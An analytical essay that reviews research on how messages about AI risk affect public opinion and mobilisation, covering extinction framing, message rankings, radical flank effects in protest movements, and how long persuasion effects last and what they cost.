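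A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the scale. Most of these moves would not show up in a poll that reports only how many people are "concerned", because most of those people would start and end on the same side of the cutoff. The scale has four steps, so if the moves were spread evenly across them, about 7 in 100 people would cross the cutoff. That is an effect of roughly 7 percentage points, measured immediately after people had read five alarming stories in a row. The conversion is rough, and on a ten-point version of the question in June, the effect was too weak to pass the adjusted test.

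The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both kinds of harm. However, people filling in a rating scale can rate every harm as serious, while newspapers, research funders and legislators have to choose which harms to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point about institutions. It also cites other researchers who think influential policy agendas have pushed documented harms out of view, a claim that experiments on readers can't settle.

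### The case against extinction messages

Making people believe in a danger is easier than getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction will not build a movement and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, and want more regulation of AI, so they were criticising their own side's methods.

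They gave three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, but they can't relate to being killed by a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues added that the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit had hardly affected Google searches for "AI regulation". Those searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT.

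They then tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and weapons of mass destruction. Extinction came last, behind inequality and mental health. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth out of six, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

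This was a ranking exercise with no control group. A ranking only compares the messages with each other, so it can't show that the jobs messages would persuade anyone to act, or that the extinction messages would not. It also relies on people to predict what would move them. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

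The psychological argument is weaker than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. In 2022, a project involving 21 laboratories also could not reproduce one of the best-known results of the theory that people respond defensively to reminders of death. If readers generally dismissed warnings about human extinction, Hoes and Gilardi should have found no effect or a negative one, but they found that people took the danger somewhat more seriously.

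Millions of people marched against nuclear weapons, which is another difficulty for the idea that fear of thinking about death keeps people from protesting. Trippenbach and colleagues replied that in 1983 many people still remembered bombed cities, so they could relate nuclear war to their own experience. That may explain why the danger felt real, but not why fear of thinking about death didn't stop them from marching. Trippenbach and colleagues also counted the film *The Day After* as a success in changing opinion and policy, though Fiske's review found that it didn't change views on policy.

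In the search data, a child's death got more attention than a statement by scientists, as Zucker's work on obtrusive issues would predict. But this compares an event with a message, so it is little help in deciding how to word a warning. A steady level of concern is also hard to interpret, because warnings may have had no effect, or they may have offset the reassurance people got from using chatbots every day.

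### Which harms move people to act

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, supports part of the argument. The group reported in Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that it tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people, and that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

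Both studies therefore rank extinction last, using different methods in different countries. Their results differ on what works best, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental messages. The index only compares the arguments with one another, so it can't show how many extra people each would bring into a campaign. If the participants were divided equally, about 315 people saw each argument. With groups that size, if about a quarter of people take an action, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points between two arguments could plausibly be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is probably real, but the order of the arguments in the middle may be due to chance.

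The Climate Emergency Fund, which has funded Social Change Lab, would presumably welcome the finding about the environment. Social Change Lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment might not bring people into a real campaign.

The argument that alarmed people most was not the one that mobilised them most. Transformer reported that in Social Change Lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. One possible reason for the difference is that people can object to a data centre's planning application but may not know what to do about autonomous weapons. Campaigners who choose the messages that worry people most could easily miss the ones most likely to make them act.

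A danger also doesn't have to be present to be persuasive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* tested several stories about harm from AI, and the most compelling described one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. Extinction messages may therefore be weak partly because campaigners write them so abstractly, although an attack that kills one person is still far easier to picture than the end of humanity.

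Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that anger about chatbots and children would lead to safety testing, outside audits and liability rules, which could later restrain more dangerous systems. They admitted that legislators might stop at age limits. No experiment on messages can test that hope, because it depends on how legislators respond to the anger.

### Messengers and rival messages

Campaigners put a lot of effort into finding respected people to deliver a warning. In a 2025 experiment on AI's energy use, Abel Brodeur and two colleagues found that it made very little difference whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. The content mattered more, with negative messages raising support for regulation and lowering support for subsidising AI. The experiment doesn't show that Hinton's 2023 warning would have worked as well from anybody else, because Hinton was famous and the scientist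 in the survey was not.

Supporters of AI can use the same methods. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which telling people about scientific agreement raised their support for AI. A company could answer a warning with such a message, so an experiment that shows people only the warning will overstate the warning's effect in public.

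### The radical flank effect

A protest is also a message, and a militant protest may affect how people see the rest of the movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the militants make moderate groups look reasonable or give officials a reason to negotiate with those groups, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the militants do.

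The best evidence for a positive effect comes from Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), who ran two experiments about imaginary animal rights and climate groups with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics. Extreme demands without extreme tactics did not have this effect. Researchers including members of Social Change Lab surveyed the same Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support the moderate group Friends of the Earth more. The survey had no control group, so other news that week might have contributed.

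Violence can have the opposite effect. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) were running a survey in Barcelona when riots broke out over the eviction of squatters. Support for 15-M, a broad and mostly peaceful protest movement, was about 12 percentage points lower among people who answered after the riots. Omar Wasow (2020) found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. Trippenbach and colleagues cite his study as evidence that campaigns for public attention work, but it is equally evidence that they can backfire.

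Nonviolent disruptive protest seems to harm mainly the protesters' own reputation. DeWeerdt (2025), in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, reported an Australian-led study in which disruptive climate protests turned people against the activists, with no sign of lower support for the wider movement. A larger British trial, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles about such protests. The 2,573 people who each read one article were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue than the 649 who read none. This is one of the few experiments to measure salience, but some of the difference must come from having just read about the environment.

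AI campaigners have begun to copy the climate movement. A co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped set up the British group Pull the Plug, which joined PauseAI in February 2026 for a march past AI companies' London offices. The march drew about 300 people at its peak and briefly stopped traffic. In the United States, members of Stop AI, which has condemned violence, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The climate results suggest that blocking an entrance would do moderate AI groups little harm and might help them, while an attack on a person would probably hurt them. But many Britons already knew Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil, whereas few people can name any group that campaigns on AI risk. This makes Leicht's worry about guilt by association more plausible for AI groups.

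### How long an effect lasts and what it costs

No published trial of warnings about AI extinction seems to have questioned people again weeks later, so the best evidence on how long such effects last comes from studies of other topics. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion articles on subjects such as taxes and climate change. About half of the immediate effect on their opinions remained after ten days, and most of that remained after a month. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) found shorter-lived effects in an experiment with 2,898 Americans. Science reporting on climate change made participants' beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action, but both effects soon faded, and reading a sceptical opinion article could cancel them.

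Effects are smaller still when people have already made up their minds. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans. Seeing an ad shifted people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points on average. Most people have thought much less about AI than about presidential candidates, so there is more room to persuade them, but that room will shrink as AI becomes an election issue.

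Coppock, Ekins and Kirby also estimated that an opinion article costs about 50 cents to $3 for each reader whose mind it changes. Two of them worked for the Cato Institute, a think tank that publishes such articles, so they had some interest in a low figure. For AI, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated in 2025 how many minutes of viewing a dollar buys on YouTube channels about AI safety, but not how many viewers changed their minds. They adjusted the minutes using their own judgement of each channel's audience and message. Chen co-founded Manifund, a platform that raises money for such projects.

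The cost of each lasting change in opinion depends on how many people stay persuaded. Suppose an advertisement costs 5 cents a viewing and makes 2 in every 100 viewers more concerned, which works out to $2.50 for each person affected. If the effect has worn off for half of them ten days later, each lasting change has cost $5. If it remains for only a fifth when a legislature votes, each has cost $12.50.

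A reasonable guess from this evidence is that one article or short video about catastrophic risk from AI will raise concern by 2 to 8 percentage points among people who pay attention to it. At least half of that increase will probably disappear within a few weeks unless people encounter the message again. The effect on voting is likely to be below one point. Sustained campaigns can do more. *Messages, frames and messengers* cites Social Change Lab's finding that movements shift opinion by between a few points and a little over ten, with weaker effects on policy.

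These effects apply only to people a message reaches. If a video raises concern by 5 points among its viewers, about 53 million of the roughly 265 million American adults would have to watch it to raise the national figure by one point. An ordinary poll of a thousand people could not detect a change that small.
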